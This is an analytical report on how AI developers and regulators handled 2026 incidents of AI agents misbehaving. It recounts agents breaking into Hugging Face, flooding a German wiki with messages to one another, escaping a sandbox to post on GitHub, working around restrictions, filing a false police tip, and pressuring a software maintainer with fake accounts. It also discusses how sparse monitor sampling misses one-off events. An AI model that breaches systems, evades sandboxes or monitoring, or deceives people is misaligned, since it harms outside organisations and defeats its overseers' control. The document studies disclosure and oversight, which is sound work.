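Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company replaced the affected credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible.

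According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the break-in took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. That was six days after the break-in ended and three days after the victim announced it. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have made the connection so quickly without that announcement.

The agents left many signs of their activity. Redwood Research counted about 1,200 of them sending more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 700 joined the attack and that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, at least five weeks before the break-in.

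By the time OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and the police had received a complaint. A developer in that position has a reason to identify itself even if no law requires a report, because investigators may trace the attack to it anyway. Hugging Face also responded mildly, and its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

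Both Herbosch and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirm that OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's SB 53. US officials might still learn the details from Europe, because the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with it, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

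### What outside researchers uncovered

On 4 September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had filled an old German wiki for software developers with messages to one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history.

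OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The researchers therefore told the public about an incident that OpenAI's leaders already knew about.

News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* interprets this as a report about the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both accounts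 seem to be based on the same remarks by Regnier, who may have been referring to the earlier report on Hugging Face.

If OpenAI did file, the date would matter because the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", but Regnier declined to give the date. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets fixed deadlines. But nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so The Next Web doubts that any of those deadlines clearly applied. If OpenAI's leaders had known for four weeks before the company filed, the report would be about two weeks late under the code's 15-day limit, or perhaps not required at all if that limit didn't apply.

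A week after the wiki report, other independent researchers wrote that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about the flaw. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal report.

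Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported the most serious known case and apparently not the others. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish a violation. OpenAI probably owed no report if the agents only downloaded public files, but this is less certain if they attacked the registry and failed, because the EU definition depends on harm. The best evidence of what happened is in OpenAI's own logs, so, as often happens with self-reporting, the AI Office needs the firm's records to decide whether the firm should have reported.

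Both sets of researchers investigated agents that had used public websites. This kind of detection is seriously limited, because outsiders would have had no edit history to read if the agents had exchanged the same 17,000 messages on a private server.

### Disclosures that developers made themselves

Some disclosures came before any known accusation. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. In one case it left its isolated environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

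Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. A broader account published on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and everyday internal work. Some of these websites belonged to US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

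In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site's operators had no reason to suspect that an AI company was involved, and the tip ended up marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false tip that nobody acts on falls far below the threshold of injury or catastrophic risk at which the state laws require a report, so the police probably learned of it only because Anthropic searched its own records and chose to tell them.

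OpenAI changed its approach to disclosure after the wiki report. On 5 September it said it was "past time" for standards on reporting misalignment, the industry's term for models acting in ways their developers did not intend. On 16 September it published further cases and announced an internal framework meant to speed up incident reporting. The framework could reveal incidents that cause no damage, which the laws mostly do not cover. But it is a company policy that OpenAI can revise. A regulator could not punish a breach of it as California can punish a breach of a developer's published safety framework, unless OpenAI made it part of that framework.

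The timing suggests that outside discovery prompted some of this openness. OpenAI issued its statement on Hugging Face five days after the victim's, confirmed the wiki incident one day after the researchers' report, and released its framework 11 days after that confirmation. The economic models predict this, since a firm gains less from silence once someone else has the facts. They explain Anthropic's October account less well, because no outsider is known to have found the police tip. Still, by October a developer could reasonably expect researchers, journalists and regulators to be looking for incidents like these.

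### How regulators responded

The Commission's public tone hardened on 11 September, when Regnier said that developers needed to get their advanced models under control and that, in extreme cases, the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

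Formal steps came more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said on 14 October that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisation.

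In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, Bloomberg reported. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any case will have to address the AI Act's exemption for research and testing. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the attack fell outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. Herbosch disagrees. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased research model, but it also named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of those involved, and it had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. The exemption is harder to apply to a model that customers could already use,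 if any of those customers were in Europe. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could also treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

OpenAI's decision to file does not settle whether the event had to be reported. A company may report an event it thinks is exempt because a report costs little, while failing to file a required one could bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

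California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. If the emergency office is right about the threshold, he cannot base a case on a missing incident report and would need another ground, such as a failure to follow OpenAI's published safety framework. The office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. According to the same article, the law did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the takeover of the German wiki either.

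The US Federal Trade Commission can subpoena companies whether or not they have a duty to report incidents. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

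The FTC can use a subpoena to get information about events that no reporting law covers, including ones the company decided were too minor to report. But a subpoena comes late, because the FTC has to suspect a problem before it knows what to ask for. In this case, it already knew where to look from what the companies and researchers had disclosed. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for records, with little success.

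### An alleged breach based on published documents

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The allegation concerns OpenAI's published safety framework, which the law requires the company to follow, rather than an unreported incident.

In the framework it published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of danger (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and place the model in one of three risk tiers for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no such tiers in the documents it published with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

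OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. That answer works better for cyberattacks, where OpenAI had placed Astra in its highest risk category, than for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not assess. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control.

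The tiers are missing from the published documents, but OpenAI may have assigned them and kept the results internal. A court would then have to decide whether the framework, or SB 53's separate requirement to summarise risk assessments, obliged OpenAI to publish them. If all three allegations succeeded, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

The Midas Project could make this complaint without an insider or access to OpenAI's systems because SB 53 requires developers to publish their promises and, with each release, a report. Researchers found overdue clinical trial results in much the same way. Nobody outside a company can compare its incidents with its incident reports, because neither is public.

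### Whether developers detect their own incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) seems to show that developers detect very few incidents but handle those few well. The study started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and excluded cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. This left 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. The organisations involved had detected 24 (5 per cent) of these through internal monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had revealed the other 456.

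Mumtaz and colleagues then checked whether the public record contained signs of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They found at least partial signs for 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5 per cent) and 24 of the 456 externally detected ones (5.3 per cent). They conclude that internal monitoring is strongly associated with compliance and plausibly improves it.

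Much of that gap comes from the study's method. The study measures monitoring by how an incident was detected and by keywords in news reports. An incident that a company detected itself therefore starts with evidence of monitoring that one detected by a journalist lacks, so the finding that the first group scores higher on monitoring is close to circular.

The database also doesn't reliably show who detects most incidents, because it contains only those that became public. Suppose companies detect 1,000 incidents and quietly fix all but 24, while outsiders detect 500 and publicise 456. The database would show companies detecting 5 per cent of incidents when they detected two-thirds. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

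The study's other measures have similar weaknesses. It found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9 per cent of the incidents classed as serious enough to require one. But firms can send confidential reports that never appear in a news story, so this figure partly reflects whether reports became public. The sample also begins in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the AI Act, so many of the organisations had no such duty at the time. The study usefully describes which AI failures reach the public and gives some support to the view that outsiders matter, but it can't show how much reporting would improve with better monitoring.

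The 2026 incidents give more direct evidence of how monitoring falls short. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. A monitor that reads a random 20 per cent of records, and misses nothing in them, has a 20 per cent chance of catching a problem that appears in one record and an 89 per cent chance of catching one that appears in ten. Such a monitor will catch most recurring problems but miss most one-off events, even though a single event can do the damage.

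In Anthropic's review of its tests, the first scan missed one of four incidents, even though the company already knew what kind of behaviour it was looking for. Hugging Face's first automated scan after the break-in found only a quarter of the exposed passwords and keys that the company later recovered. An early incident report based on results like these would understate what happened, which is a good reason to require updates.

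### Victims and invited investigators

Victims have the strongest reason to detect an intrusion, but some are much better able to do so than others. Hugging Face has security engineers, automatic alerts and the skills to reconstruct an attack, while a dormant wiki has almost nobody watching it. Even a capable victim may be unable to identify the culprit, as happened with Hugging Face, so the regulator may know of an incident for days without knowing which developer should have reported it.

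Outside investigators can learn more if the developer gives them access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research early access to its records. Redwood says OpenAI shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and made staff available while OpenAI was still investigating. That is far more than any of the state laws would have required in an incident report.

OpenAI restricted the investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, according to Mission Local. They could therefore report in detail what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored a warning. For a regulator, knowing whether they had is at least as important, because it separates an accident from negligence.

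Both companies have since made such access more permanent. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

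These evaluators may detect incidents that no outsider could see, but they began too recently to have found any of those in the table, so they have no record to be judged on yet. The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or withdraw their access, whereas the AI companies selected these organisations and agreed the terms with them. The audit trial in Gujarat showed that an evaluator's independence depends partly on who can end the arrangement.

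Government testers don't depend on a developer in quite the same way. In July the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Lemieux and Abouzeid value its report because it gives the number of test runs as well as the number that went wrong. Most developer disclosures describe only the failures, so readers can't tell whether a model misbehaved once in ten runs or once in ten million.

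### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Staff are often the first to know about a problem, and the evidence from May suggests that someone at OpenAI saw early signs of trouble. Whether employees tell an authority depends on what they think will happen to them if they do.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety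 concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company that gives evaluators access to its secrets needs rules about who may tell them what. But even a justified dismissal for breaking those rules can discourage other employees from speaking up, because they see the dismissal but not the evidence for it. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages to staff about the dismissals had already made employees less willing to disagree openly about safety.

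SB 53 would offer limited help to an employee in this position, because its whistleblower protections do not cover talking to an outside evaluator such as METR. To get clear protection, the employee would have to go to the government, which is a much bigger step than talking to an evaluator the company invited in.

### What the public record leaves out

No incident reports have been published, but California keeps them confidential, so developers may have sent none or several. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also said that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. If so, a developer could fully comply without filing one.

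The EU's file is not public either. The status of the Hugging Face report is known because people talked about it, and the conflicting accounts of the wiki report show how unreliable such talk is. The Commission could end the confusion by publishing how many incident reports it receives and when, without releasing their contents.

The table also almost certainly omits some incidents. OpenAI has said that it will need months to review its agents' activity logs, and it has been notifying "dozens of third parties", according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Only a few organisations have appeared in public accounts. Some of the others may have been notified only as a precaution, but it is unlikely that all of them were. The dates may change too. Transluce used public traces that OpenAI did not control to move the earliest known activity of this kind from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

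The public record is not enough to rank companies. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed such failures, and KQED warned that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers did not mean they had had no failures. Meta has since disclosed incidents. Developers also differ in how many agents they run, how much internet access they allow and how carefully they read the logs, and they publish too little about these differences for anyone to calculate incident rates.
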